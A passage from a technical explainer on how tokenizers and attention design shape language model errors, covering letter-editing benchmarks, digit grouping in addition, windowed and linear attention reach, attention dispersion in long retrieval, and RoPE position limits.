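| Task | Subword, real words | Subword, random strings | Byte, real words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell out | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Delete a letter | 41.1% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Replace a letter | 32.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
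| Insert a letter | 31.5% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| Swap two letters | 18.0% | 89.5% | 100% |

The comparison between byte and subword models is confounded by computation, because a byte model processes four to five times as many positions for the same text. The first and middle columns avoid this problem because they come from the same subword model. Its tokenizer has few long entries that match random letters, so it splits random strings into short pieces, which the model edits well. The model also swapped whole words in a sentence 98.8% of the time, so it had learned what swapping means. It lacked reliable access to the order of letters inside familiar tokens. The random strings may also have been easier because they were short, since the example that Wang and colleagues print, "bdj", has only three letters.

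This implies that a subword model should edit nonsense better than common words, and the same reasoning applies to whole scripts. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, note that subword models can score close to 100% on character-editing tasks in Amharic, even with almost no Amharic in their training data. Their vocabularies typically have no merged entries for the script, so they already read it as bytes. A high byte share can therefore be a good sign for spelling tasks but still a warning about cost and coverage.

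### When reading bytes doesn't help

A model whose configuration lists bytes as the input can still be poor at editing the letters in a word. *From Bytes to Ideas* (Videau, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2025) introduced AU-Net, which reads bytes but combines them into one vector per word for most of its layers. On CUTE, a version with roughly 7 billion parameters was better than a subword model at spelling words out (97.3% against 91.5%), but its gains on editing were small. It scored 22.3% against 16.4% at deleting letters, 12.3% against 7.6% at replacing them, and 1.9% against 1.6% at swapping them. It was slightly worse at inserting letters (7.8% against 9.6%).

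The gap between AU-Net's 1.9% and the near-perfect scores of the byte models is partly due to training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on this kind of task, while Videau and colleagues tested AU-Net without doing so. AU-Net's design probably matters too, since its 7-billion-parameter version has 3 layers that work on bytes and 32 that work on words.

Edman and Fraser tested that kind of design directly, though not AU-Net itself. They trained small 12-layer models and then continued training them only on CUTE tasks:

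- With all 12 layers working on bytes, the model scored 94.0%.
- With the middle 10 layers working on words, it scored 0.0%.
- When those 10 layers got byte-level attention back but kept their other computation at the word level, the score rose to 64.0%.
- With the reverse arrangement, it was 1.4%.

So performance on CUTE depends mostly on attention between individual bytes. Word-level layers reduced accuracy less in 24-layer models, most of which scored above 90% after training on CUTE alone. The loss grew again when CUTE tasks made up only 1% of the extra training data, which is closer to how developers train real models. In that setting, the all-byte model scored 55.8% and the subword model 33.1%, while a byte model with 18 of its 24 layers at the word level, most of them preceded by a single byte layer, scored 17.8%.

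Bolmo, the byte-reading version of Olmo 3 mentioned earlier, has a similar layout, with one byte-level layer before its word-level layers and four after them. Edman and Fraser report that it scored only 78.6% on CUTE, against 72.9% for its subword counterpart, and this layout may be one reason. Someone inspecting a byte model should therefore check how many layers let individual bytes attend to each other. Developers use few of these layers because they slow the model down. Edman and Fraser's 24-layer subword model ran 3.6 times as fast as the all-byte one.

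Training can also repair much of the weakness without changing the vocabulary. Sims and colleagues randomly replaced some tokens in the training text with two shorter tokens that spell the same string, so "example" might appear as one token in one sentence and as "exam" and "ple" in another. The number of splits was a tenth of the number of tokens. After fine-tuning on word games, such as picking the word with the most n's, a 50-million-parameter model trained this way became nearly perfect at them, while an identical model with standard training did not. Both models used unsplit tokens during fine-tuning. Brief extra training with random splits had much the same effect on a model that had already finished ordinary training.

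Two models with the same tokenizer file can differ greatly in spelling ability. If developers disclose that they used random splitting, a forecaster should expect fewer spelling errors.

### How a cause can be a poor predictor

The swap results and the counting results are compatible, because Wang and colleagues changed whether the model reads tokens at all, while *CharBench* measured whether some ways of splitting a word are worse than others. Suppose a tokenizer lowers a model's accuracy from 99% to 80% on every word, however it splits the word. Removing the tokenizer would then eliminate 19 of every 20 errors, but the correlation between token count and errors would be zero.

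Token count may also be the wrong thing to measure. For the tasks in *CharBench* that ask for a letter's position, the best predictor of GPT-4o's errors was the length of the token containing that letter, with correlations of about −0.25. This makes sense, because a long token hides the positions of more letters. If a letter is a token by itself, the model only has to work out how many letters come before it. The relationship is slightly stronger in Llama 3.1 405B and almost disappears in Mistral-7B.

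Models also differ in what they have learned about each token, even when they come from the same company. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini use the same token IDs for "book" and "cook", which suggests that they share a tokenizer. Yet GPT-4o found the last occurrence of a letter 63% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-4o mini. In the counting task, the strings that one model got wrong barely overlapped with those that another got wrong, so no list of difficult words based on a tokenizer could have predicted both sets of errors.

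A more realistic forecast covers a whole class of tasks. For a subword model that answers immediately and has no special training in spelling, swapping letters should be much harder than spelling words out. Locating a letter should be harder than counting its occurrences, and harder still when the letter is inside a long token. Finding the exact error rates requires running the model.

### Adding numbers cut into threes

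Token boundaries have a more visible effect on arithmetic, because a digit's position determines its value. Tokenizers differ in how they split numbers. GPT-3 used plain byte-pair encoding, which might make 710 one token but split 711 into two. Llama 1 and 2 used one token per digit. The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 groups digits in threes from the left, leaving any shorter group at the end.

People who write numbers with commas group them from the right, so that the groups always stand for units, thousands, millions and so on. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, suspected that grouping from the left would cause errors, and illustrated the problem with 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. The tokens line up like this, with the value of each group in brackets:

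| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 (× 10,000) | 208 (× 10) | 0 (× 1) |
| Second number | 352 (× 10,000) | 945 (× 10) | 6 (× 1) |
| Answer | 118 (× 100,000) | 315 (× 100) | 36 (× 1) |

The tokens of the two numbers line up by place value, but the answer, 1183153, has one more digit, so its tokens cover different place values. Adding the first tokens gives 830 + 352 = 1182. Adding the second tokens gives 208 + 945 = 1153, which carries 1 to the left and turns 1182 into 1183. The answer's first token holds only the first three of these digits, 118. Its second token, 315, combines the remaining 3 with the first two digits of 153.

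Commas fix the alignment of the digit groups. In 8,302,080 + 3,529,456, each group of the answer is the sum of the two groups in the same position: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536, which gives 11,831,536.

Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, with eight solved examples in each prompt. Adding commas to the numbers raised its accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. These were the March 2023 versions, so the figures are dated, but the experiment is still a good example of how to isolate a tokenizer's effect. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well as commas, so familiarity with commas didn't explain the improvement. Separators that kept the left-to-right groups didn't help, so the extra tokens didn't explain it either.

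GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time when the numbers were written without commas and the answer was longer than either number being added. The first three digits of its answers were always correct. Almost every wrong answer had an error in the fourth digit, the one that spills over in the worked example.

Misaligned tokens don't always lead to errors. In the same experiment, GPT-3.5 got 844 of 900 problems right when the answer was as long as at least one of the two numbers. Six of the nine length combinations in those problems paired numbers of different lengths, so their tokens didn't line up. A forecaster who predicted an error for every misaligned pair would have been wrong about most of them. Singh and Strouse expected the grouping to matter, but they describe the fourth-digit pattern as a surprise, so they explained it only after seeing the results.

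### Longer sums and newer models

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested newer models on much longer numbers. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 random additions and asked for "just the answer". The models included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Every model that worked without a code tool became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, though some models did better on certain lengths than on slightly shorter ones.

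Most of the wrong answers were misalignment errors or close carry errors. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. For 555555 + 123456, the correct answer is 679011, but moving the first number one place to the left gives 5679006. In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Together, these two kinds accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude mostly made carry errors, and the other two mostly misaligned the numbers.

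The misalignment errors clearly reflected how the tokenizer splits numbers. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, and its accuracy was higher at lengths divisible by three, where no shorter token is left over at the end. Misalignment errors also followed a three-digit cycle in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not in Gemini and Gemma, which use one token per digit. The size of the errors fit this pattern too, as GPT-4o and Claude most often shifted a number by three places, and Gemini and Gemma by one.

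Models that used single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, although these patterns might suggest that such tokens are safer. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help models keep numbers aligned, and that mixing tokens of different lengths cancels part of the benefit. The comparison can't confirm this, because all the single-digit models came from Google and the others came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so their training methods also differed. Gemma 4 31B also splits numbers into single digits, so it is reasonable to forecast that its accuracy won't rise and fall in steps of three and that any misalignments will usually be by one place, but the tokenizer gives no reason to expect few misalignments.

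Carry errors have less to do with token boundaries. A model writes its answer from left to right, but carries travel from right to left, so it must anticipate them. Bie and colleagues found that a simple model fits many of these errors. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it gets through a sum with n close carries is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries. With p at 2%, a model would correctly answer about 90% of 25-digit sums, which have around 5 close carries, and 74% of 75-digit sums, which have around 15. Misalignment errors would lower both figures. The formula could be used to forecast errors by estimating p from short sums and then predicting the results for long ones. Bie and colleagues instead estimated p from the same long sums they used to check the pattern. Several models also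 did better than the formula predicts at the last close carry in a sum.

### What written reasoning changes

Written reasoning lets a model replace an awkward tokenization with a better one. When Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 examples that repeated each problem with commas in the numbers before answering, it did nearly as well as when the original problems had commas. Spelling out a word similarly helps by separating its letters into different tokens.

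Results from Wang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much it could help to spell a word out before swapping its letters. Their largest subword model spelled words out correctly 81.8% of the time, swapped letters in random strings correctly 89.5% of the time, and joined separate letters back into a word correctly 82.0% of the time. If the three steps failed independently, doing them in sequence would work about 0.818 × 0.895 × 0.820 = 60% of the time, compared with 18% for swapping letters in the word directly. They didn't test this sequence, and the estimate also assumes that a spelled-out word is as easy to edit as a random string.

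Reasoning also helped on the Spelling Bee. Tuck and Verma measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of listed words that are valid with the share of valid words that the model finds. Turning reasoning on raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 0.36 to 0.68 at its best settings. But Qwen3 14B got worse as its reasoning allowance grew.

The most recent comparison of letter counting is the nudge experiment described earlier, in which models made almost no mistakes with reasoning on. A reasonable forecast for a frontier model in late 2026 is therefore a near-perfect score on single words with reasoning on. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored at opposite extremes on the same made-up word, so their results are too far apart to support a specific forecast for that setting.

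The addition results are older. Bie and colleagues also don't report how much hidden reasoning each model used before giving "just the answer", so their results don't separate performance with reasoning from performance without it. Their error rates shouldn't be applied to the frontier models of late 2026, which need new measurements with and without hidden reasoning.

The three-digit cycle is a better candidate for a forecast about a new model, even a closed one. Some companies offer a service that counts the tokens in a text, and Bie and colleagues used Anthropic's to infer how Claude Opus 4.1 splits numbers. If the count goes up at 1, 4, 7 and 10 digits, the tokenizer groups digits in threes. The count is the same whether the grouping starts from the left or the right, so the forecaster has to assume a direction. If it starts from the left, accuracy on long sums without reasoning should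 peak at lengths divisible by three. If the count goes up with every digit, there should be no such peaks.

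## Working out how far attention reaches

Spelling and arithmetic errors arise within a few tokens, but other errors occur because the relevant text is far from where the model answers. A contract may define a term on page 2 and use it on page 90, and a model can apply the definition only if its attention layers carry it across the pages in between. The model's configuration sets a hard limit on that distance, called the *receptive field*. How well the model uses text inside the limit depends mostly on training.

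### The hard limit

An attention window of w tokens usually includes the current token, so a windowed layer lets each position read the w − 1 positions before it. The vectors at those positions already hold information that the layer below collected from up to w − 1 positions further back. After l layers, information can therefore have travelled at most

l × (w − 1)

tokens. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) gives this as the exact maximum, *LT2* (2026) proves it by induction on the number of layers, and many papers round it to l × w.

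Gemma 4 31B has global layers that can attend to the whole text, so the windows of its 50 local layers do not set a cutoff for the model. Each local layer has a window of 1,024 tokens and can carry information 1,023 tokens, so the five local layers between one global layer and the next can carry it 5 × 1,023 = 5,115 tokens. If the model had only its local layers, the limit would be 50 × 1,023 = 51,150 tokens, about a fifth of the longest input it accepts. A fact 60,000 tokens before the end of the prompt could not then affect the answer. Written reasoning wouldn't help, because every token the model writes is further from the fact than the end of the prompt is.

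The cutoff does apply to models that have only windowed layers. In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) trained one with 24 layers and a window of 128 tokens, which gives a reach of about 3,000 tokens. As the calculation implies, it did poorly on long texts in needle-in-a-haystack tests, where a model must retrieve a fact hidden in the text.

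The calculation can show that a model will fail, but not that it will succeed. In *InfiX-V1* (2026), the first layer has full attention, and after that every three windowed layers are followed by another full one. Each windowed layer therefore receives vectors that already draw on the whole text. Yet simply replacing full layers with windowed ones in that ratio made the model worse. Adding key and value heads to the windowed layers, which lets them carry more information but doesn't extend their reach, brought a test model's performance close to that of the version with full attention throughout.

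### Why the usable range is shorter

If a layer spreads its attention evenly over a window of 1,024 tokens, the token at the far edge gets 1/1,024 of the weight. Information from almost two windows back has to pass through two such layers, so its share falls to about one in a million. Nearer tokens keep a larger share because their information can arrive by many routes. Each layer also adds its result to its input, so a position's own information passes directly from layer to layer, while information from far away arrives as a series of small additions.

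For these two reasons, MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* puts the usable range at roughly one window, however many layers there are. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the range grows with depth, but less than proportionally. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) had found something similar in image networks, where a pixel's influence followed a bell curve that covered only a fraction of the theoretical range. None of this is a strict bound for language models, because a trained layer can concentrate its attention on a distant token.

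*Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama 3.1 8B, a full-attention model, after restricting each token to attend only to the first four tokens of the text and the 124 most recent. Across its 32 layers, the model still had a theoretical reach of about 3,900 tokens, but on needle tests only 2,000 tokens long it found the hidden fact between 15% and 41% of the time, depending on the version of the test. Some of that loss may come from imposing a window on a model trained without one.

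Standard benchmarks can miss this kind of damage. With a window of 64 tokens, a range of models kept 99% of their average score on six common benchmarks, most of which consist of short multiple-choice questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that require a written solution, the same window reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 75.6% to zero.

### What a fixed-size memory loses

Some models use *linear attention* or related recurrent layers instead of windows. These layers compress all the earlier text into a table of numbers, S, whose size never changes. A simple version updates the table at each token t by adding the product of the token's value and key vectors:

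S(t) = γ S(t − 1) + v(t) k(t)ᵀ

The layer reads from the table by multiplying it by the current query. There is no cutoff, but old information fades because the decay factor γ is below one. With γ = 0.999, a token's contribution falls to 37% after 1,000 tokens and to about 0.005% after 10,000.

Removing the decay exposes a different problem. If all keys have length one and the query equals k(j), the layer reads out

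v(j) + the sum over all other tokens i of (k(i) · k(j)) v(i)

The unwanted terms disappear only if every other key is perpendicular to k(j). A 64-dimensional space has room for only 64 mutually perpendicular keys, so the tokens of a longer text inevitably mix to some extent. Newer designs such as Gated DeltaNet learn what to erase, but the erasing happens before the question arrives. Ordinary attention still has every key and value when the question arrives, but its memory use grows with the length of the text.

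Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues compared their windowed Llama with versions that other researchers had converted to linear attention plus a window of the same size. One version, LoLCATs, scored between 3% and 7% on the 2,000-token needle tests, well below the windowed Llama, even though its memory has no cutoff. Such conversions involve little extra training, so the result is weaker evidence about models trained with linear attention from the start.

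### Which layers retrieve distant text

Most hybrids combine a few full-attention layers with layers that need less compute. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (June 2026), Qiao, Xu and colleagues tested which kind of layer lets a model use distant text. They trained six hybrids of about 217 million parameters each on texts of up to 16,000 tokens. Each had 18 layers, alternating between full attention and a more efficient kind. In three models, the efficient layers limited attention to windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, and in the other three they were recurrent.

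After training, they restricted either the full-attention layers or the lower-compute layers to about the last 2,048 tokens. They measured the effect with LongPPL, a model's prediction error on words that another model could predict much better after seeing the whole document. Restricting the full-attention layers sharply increased this error in all six hybrids, while restricting the lower-compute layers barely changed it.

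The second result was inevitable for the windowed hybrids, since their windows were already 2,048 tokens or shorter. It is informative for the recurrent hybrids, because their recurrent layers could in principle have retained information from the whole document, but cutting off that memory made little difference.

In a second experiment, Qiao and colleagues located the retrieval more precisely. They hid one of eight numbers in a 16,000-token text and trained a probe at each layer to identify the number from the last token's vector. Guessing would give 12.5% accuracy. In the hybrid with a 128-token window, the probe's accuracy rose from 33.1% to 76.6% across a single full-attention layer, then fell to 61.5% after the next layer, which was windowed. In the hybrid with Mamba-2, a recurrent design, one full-attention layer raised accuracy from 15.1% to 61.7%.

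A forecast about how a hybrid handles distant text should focus on its full-attention layers. Their number may matter more than their proportion. Qiao and colleagues found that small models did worse on long texts with one full layer for every three windowed ones than with equal numbers of each, but the gap closed as the models grew and had more full layers in total. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, so we can only guess that ten full layers are enough for a model like Gemma 4 31B.

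### When a longer window makes memory worse

When two hybrids differ only in window size, the one with the longer window can have worse recall. Cabannes and colleagues trained hybrids with 1.4 billion parameters that alternate windowed layers with a recurrent design called xLSTM, using windows from 128 to 2,048 tokens. On long needle tests, the accuracy of the model with the 2,048-token window fell the most.

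The model with the longest window had the worst long-range memory, but it also had the best average on short benchmarks (40.9, against 39.8 for the model with the shortest window) and the lowest prediction error on held-out code. A developer who looked only at those scores would have picked it.

The likely explanation is that most of what a model needs to predict the next word is nearby, so if a long window covers it, the other layers get little practice during training at retrieving anything from further back. Cabannes and colleagues then switched the window at random between 128 and 2,048 tokens during training, and the model outperformed those with fixed windows on both short and long tasks.

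Qiao and colleagues saw the same effect with full-attention layers and named it "Large-Window Laziness". They tracked the attention head that became best at fetching distant facts. With a 2,048-token window, it didn't begin to train effectively until about step 1,500 of 4,000, much later than with smaller windows. The disadvantage shrank as training went on, and the hybrids ended up at similar levels. Cabannes and colleagues trained on about 107 tokens per parameter, near the bottom of the 100 to 1,000 range that Qiao and colleagues studied, where the gaps were largest.

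A forecast of how window size affects a model also depends on how long the model trained, which the configuration doesn't record. Short windows did little harm in these experiments. On RULER, a set of long-text tasks, the 217-million-parameter hybrid with a 128-token window scored 35.3, and a model of the same size with full attention throughout scored 25.1. At 665 million parameters, the hybrid scored 46.1 and the full-attention model scored 47.2. Removing the position encoding from the hybrid's full-attention layers raised its scores.

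### How attention thins out

A full-attention layer can read any token, but its attention weights must add up to one. As the text gets longer, that total is spread over more tokens, which is called *attention dispersion*.

The effect is easy to bound. Suppose a layer compares a query with n tokens and the scores differ by at most d. The best case for one token is that it has the highest score, s, while all the others have s − d. Its weight is then

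exp(s) / [exp(s) + (n − 1) exp(s − d)] = e^d / (e^d + n − 1)

No token can get more than this. The table shows the bound for three values of d:

| Largest score difference | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.69 | 0.23 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 14.78 | 0.9996 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The values 5.69 and 14.78 come from Gemma 2B. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) ran a program of about 4,000 tokens through the model and recorded the difference between the highest and lowest score in each attention head. The first value is the average and the second is the maximum. In Gemma 7B the average was almost the same, 5.82, but one head reached 32.74, which is enough to focus on a single token in any text the model is likely to be given.

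Veličković and colleagues also proved that dispersion is unavoidable in models that build their inputs from a finite vocabulary and consist of continuous feedforward layers and softmax attention over the whole text. The theorem also assumes that the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax, is fixed and above zero. For any such model and any positive threshold, however small, every attention weight falls below the threshold once the text is long enough.

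The proof shows that the scores can't grow without limit. A finite vocabulary gives a bounded set of starting vectors. Continuous feedforward layers map bounded sets to bounded sets, and attention only takes weighted averages, which stay within the range of the values they average. Queries and keys are therefore bounded at every layer, and so are the scores. This means a single fixed d applies to texts of every length, so the bound above goes to zero as n grows.

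The theorem's conclusion may not hold if any of its assumptions is broken. A windowed layer never compares more than w tokens, so its n stops growing. The theorem also doesn't cover a softmax whose temperature depends on the length of the text. It doesn't give a length at which the problem starts, because that length depends on d. With d = 32.74, it would be in the trillions of tokens.

The bound also applies to one token at a time, while a useful passage usually has many. If k tokens share the top score, their combined weight can reach k e^d / (k e^d + n − k). With d = 10 and a million tokens, a 50-token passage could get 52% of the attention, compared with 2% for a single token.

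In a small experiment, Veličković and colleagues trained a model with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Lowering the temperature whenever the attention looked too spread out helped only a little, raising accuracy to 57.7% on sets of 1,024 and 14.0% on sets of 16,384.

### Searching a million tokens

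The closest study of dispersion in a realistic task is *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026). It trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model, BlockSearch, to read a collection of short documents and output the code number of the one that answers a question. The training collections had 256 documents each. The largest test used 10,000 documents (about 950,000 tokens) from MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions and passages.

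The design largely rules out position encoding as the cause of failure. Positions restart at zero in each document, and the question always comes at position 300, so the model never has to handle an unfamiliar distance.

Gollapudi and colleagues measured how much attention the correct document received in layer 19, where the model starts to converge on its answer. The table gives the median for that layer's six retrieval heads. The last column, calculated from the first row, shows what the share would have been if each extra document had competed for attention as strongly as the existing ones.

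| Documents | Correct answers | Attention on the correct document | Expected from the number of documents alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 0.823 | – |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 0.478 | 0.70 |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 0.102 | 0.48 |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 0.018 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.19 |

The layer's output shrank by only about a third, but the correct document's share of it fell from 0.91 to 0.01. So later layers received a signal of roughly normal strength that came almost entirely from the wrong documents.

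Gollapudi and colleagues attribute the collapse to dispersion. If dispersion means the effect of a larger n, it explains only part of the collapse. The odds in favour of the correct document fell by a factor of about 2,800. Having 20 times as many documents accounts for a factor of 20, and the remaining factor of 140 comes from the correct document's score falling relative to the others. This may be because attention in earlier layers was dispersing too, so the query that reached layer 19 was already worse.

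The larger collections were also harder. The full set contains 24 misleading documents chosen for each question, but the 500-document version contains the correct answers to the 400 questions and only 100 other documents, so most questions had none of their misleading documents in it. A conventional search model of the same size fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. Attention dispersing across documents can't explain that drop, because this model compares the question with each document separately. The gap between 20.2% and BlockSearch's 0.2% is therefore a fairer measure of the damage from attention.

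### How far the repairs go

*Scalable softmax* multiplies every score by s log N, where N is the number of documents and s is a number the model learns. If the correct document's score is Δ above that of a typical competitor, its weight becomes roughly

1 / (1 + N^(1 − sΔ))

which doesn't shrink with N as long as sΔ is at least 1. In BlockSearch, this raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. The correct document still got only 2% of the attention in layer 19, so the condition evidently didn't hold there.

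Gollapudi and colleagues also tried *routing*, in which the model scores all the documents at layer 16 and passes only the best 256 to later layers, so those layers handle only as many documents as the model trained with. Accuracy rose to 18.8%, and combining both methods gave about 20%, matching the conventional search model. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, routing alone raised accuracy from 0.5% to 78.5%, compared with 79.5% for the search model. Adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator, which lets a head leave some attention unused, barely helped.

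The repairs therefore removed most of the extra damage from attention, but the model still got four out of five MS MARCO questions wrong. The repairs also delay the decline more than they stop it. On LIMIT, a test built from short biographies, the version with both repairs scored 50.1% with 46 biographies and 13.5% with 10,000. The search model scored 2.9% on the larger set.

A more radical option is to replace the softmax with a function that can give a token exactly zero weight. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) uses a family of such functions called entmax. The easiest of these to calculate, sparsemax, subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the weights add up to one. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1 and the weights are 1, 0 and 0, compared with 0.67,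 0.24 and 0.09 under softmax. Adding a million more tokens with a score of 0 would not change these weights under sparsemax, but would leave the top token with almost no weight under softmax.

A fixed threshold rule can also discard tokens that matter, so Vasylenko and colleagues let each head learn to adjust its scores to the length of the text. Their model trained on sequences of 64 tokens and scored 95.3% on an artificial recall task at 65,000 tokens. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. It uses entmax to choose a varying number of text blocks, then ordinary softmax within them. It roughly matched the accuracy of full attention while skipping 75% of the text.

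### From the configuration to the score gap

For a model with only windowed layers, the configuration is enough for a firm forecast: beyond l × (w − 1) tokens, a planted fact will have no effect on the answer. If a model has full-attention layers, the configuration gives only the score gap that its heads would need. Setting the bound to one half and solving for d gives

d = ln(n − 1)

At Gemma 4 31B's maximum input of 262,144 tokens, a head in a global layer needs a gap of about 12.5 to put half its attention on one token, or 8.6 for a 50-token passage. Each doubling of the text adds about 0.7 to the gap a global layer needs. A local layer never needs more than 6.9 for one token. These figures don't apply if the softmax adjusts to length or the model selects blocks of text, which the configuration or model code should show.

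The weights determine whether any head reaches the required gap, so an inspector has to measure it. The inspector plants a fact in texts of several lengths, finds the heads that attend to it, and records the log-odds of their attention, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of their attention that goes to the fact.

Measuring attention at one length isn't enough to predict it at longer ones, as the last column of the BlockSearch table shows, but measuring at two lengths works much better. Between 500 and 1,000 documents, the log-odds fell from 1.59 to −0.09, a drop of 1.68 for one doubling. There are 4.3 doublings between 500 and 10,000, so continuing at that rate gives −5.7, or an attention share of 0.003. The measured share was 0.002, while the estimate from the number of documents alone was 0.19. This is a check against a known result for one model on one task, but anyone with a model's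 weights could make the same calculation before running the longest test.

The error rate has to be measured separately because it can't be worked out from the attention share alone. With 2,500 documents, the correct one received a tenth of the attention in BlockSearch's retrieval heads, but the model still chose it 44% of the time.

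## Finding the length at which position information fails

Unlike BlockSearch, most models number their tokens consecutively from the first to the last. A long enough text therefore produces distances that the position encoding can't represent well or that the model never learned to use. Several papers from 2026 try to calculate the length at which this happens. The basic arithmetic is exact and useful, but the limits people have derived from it have so far been poor predictions.

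### How RoPE turns distance into angles

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. At position p, it turns the arrow of pair n through an angle of p θ(n) radians, where

θ(n) = b^(−2n/d), for n = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

Here d is the head size, the number of entries in each query or key vector, and b is the *base*, which configurations list as `rope_theta`. The first pair turns by one radian per token, and each later pair turns more slowly.

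When a layer compares a query with a key m tokens earlier, only the difference between their angles matters. Leaving aside the division by √d, the score is

s(m) = a(0) cos(m θ(0) + φ(0)) + a(1) cos(m θ(1) + φ(1)) + …

The strengths a and starting angles φ come from the two token vectors, and the distance only changes how far each pair has turned. A pair comes back to its starting angle after

λ(n) = 2π / θ(n) = 2π b^(2n/d)

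tokens, which is its wavelength. A head size of 128 gives 64 pairs, with these wavelengths:

| Pair | Base 10,000 | Base 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest (n = 0) | 6.3 tokens | 6.3 tokens |
| Middle (n = 32) | 628 | 6,283 |
| Slowest (n = 63) | about 54,400 | about 5.06 million |

The pairs together can still distinguish distant tokens from near ones beyond the longest wavelength, so that wavelength is not a hard limit. With base 10,000, when the slowest pair has made one full turn, the next-slowest has made 1.15 turns and is 56 degrees from its starting angle.

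### The length the model trained on

Comparing the wavelengths with the training length gives a more reliable warning. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) states that most Qwen2.5 models were trained on texts of up to 32,768 tokens, with a base of 1,000,000. At a head size of 128, 24 of the 64 pairs have wavelengths longer than 32,768 tokens, so they never completed a turn in training. The slowest pair turned by at most 2.3 degrees. At 131,072 tokens it turns by 9.3 degrees, and training did not cover most of that range.

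Why unfamiliar angles do so much damage is less clear. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, a 2026 conference paper, traces the damage to "sink" tokens, which a head attends to when there is nothing useful to retrieve. Sinks work because a head's queries and keys form two separate clusters, and long inputs break up that separation. The paper's fix, which rotates only some of the dimensions, at high speed, improved the results of models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on long-text benchmarks.

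The more common repair is to slow the rotations, which a method called YaRN does mainly to the slow pairs. Slowing Qwen2.5's slowest pair by a factor of four brings its angle at 131,072 tokens back to 2.3 degrees. But slower rotation also makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* argues that slowing the rotations works when the relationships in a long text are stretched versions of those in shorter ones, as they roughly are in natural language. Slowing them can fail when a task depends on a fixed distance, such as finding the token just before a given one.

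The advertised context length may depend on such a repair. Qwen lists 131,072 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B, but according to the technical report, the model reaches this length with YaRN and a second method, Dual Chunk Attention. A copy of the instruction-tuned version's configuration on Hugging Face allows 32,768 positions and does not enable RoPE scaling. Someone who deploys the model with that file and sends it 100,000 tokens is using it at about three times its training length without the repair.

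The length at which position information fails also depends on the layer type. Olmo 3 uses YaRN only in the 8 of its 32 layers that have full attention, according to *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026). The other 24 use windowed attention, so longer texts don't expose them to new distances between tokens.

### Bounds on the base

Training on longer texts removes the problem of unfamiliar angles, but the base may still be too small. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derived a minimum base for each text length from the requirement that an attention head attend more to similar tokens than to random ones. It also found that a model with too small a base can keep a low prediction error on long texts while losing the ability to retrieve facts from them, so a low average error doesn't show that the base is large enough.

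Liu (2026), in *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation*, adds depth and numerical precision. The argument treats the slowest pair as the model's global ruler, which should turn very little over the whole text. Its speed is roughly 1/b, so over L tokens it turns by L/b radians. Liu requires the cosine of that angle to stay above a threshold ε and assumes that the loss multiplies across N layers:

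cos(L/b)^N ≥ ε, which gives b ≥ L / arccos(ε^(1/N))

With 32 layers and ε = 0.95, the base must be about 18 times the text length. Liu compared this minimum and the 2024 one with the bases of existing models:

| Model | Layers | Text length | Base | 2024 minimum | Liu's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 4k | 10,000 | 27,000 | 72,394 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8k | 500,000 | 84,000 | 144,785 |
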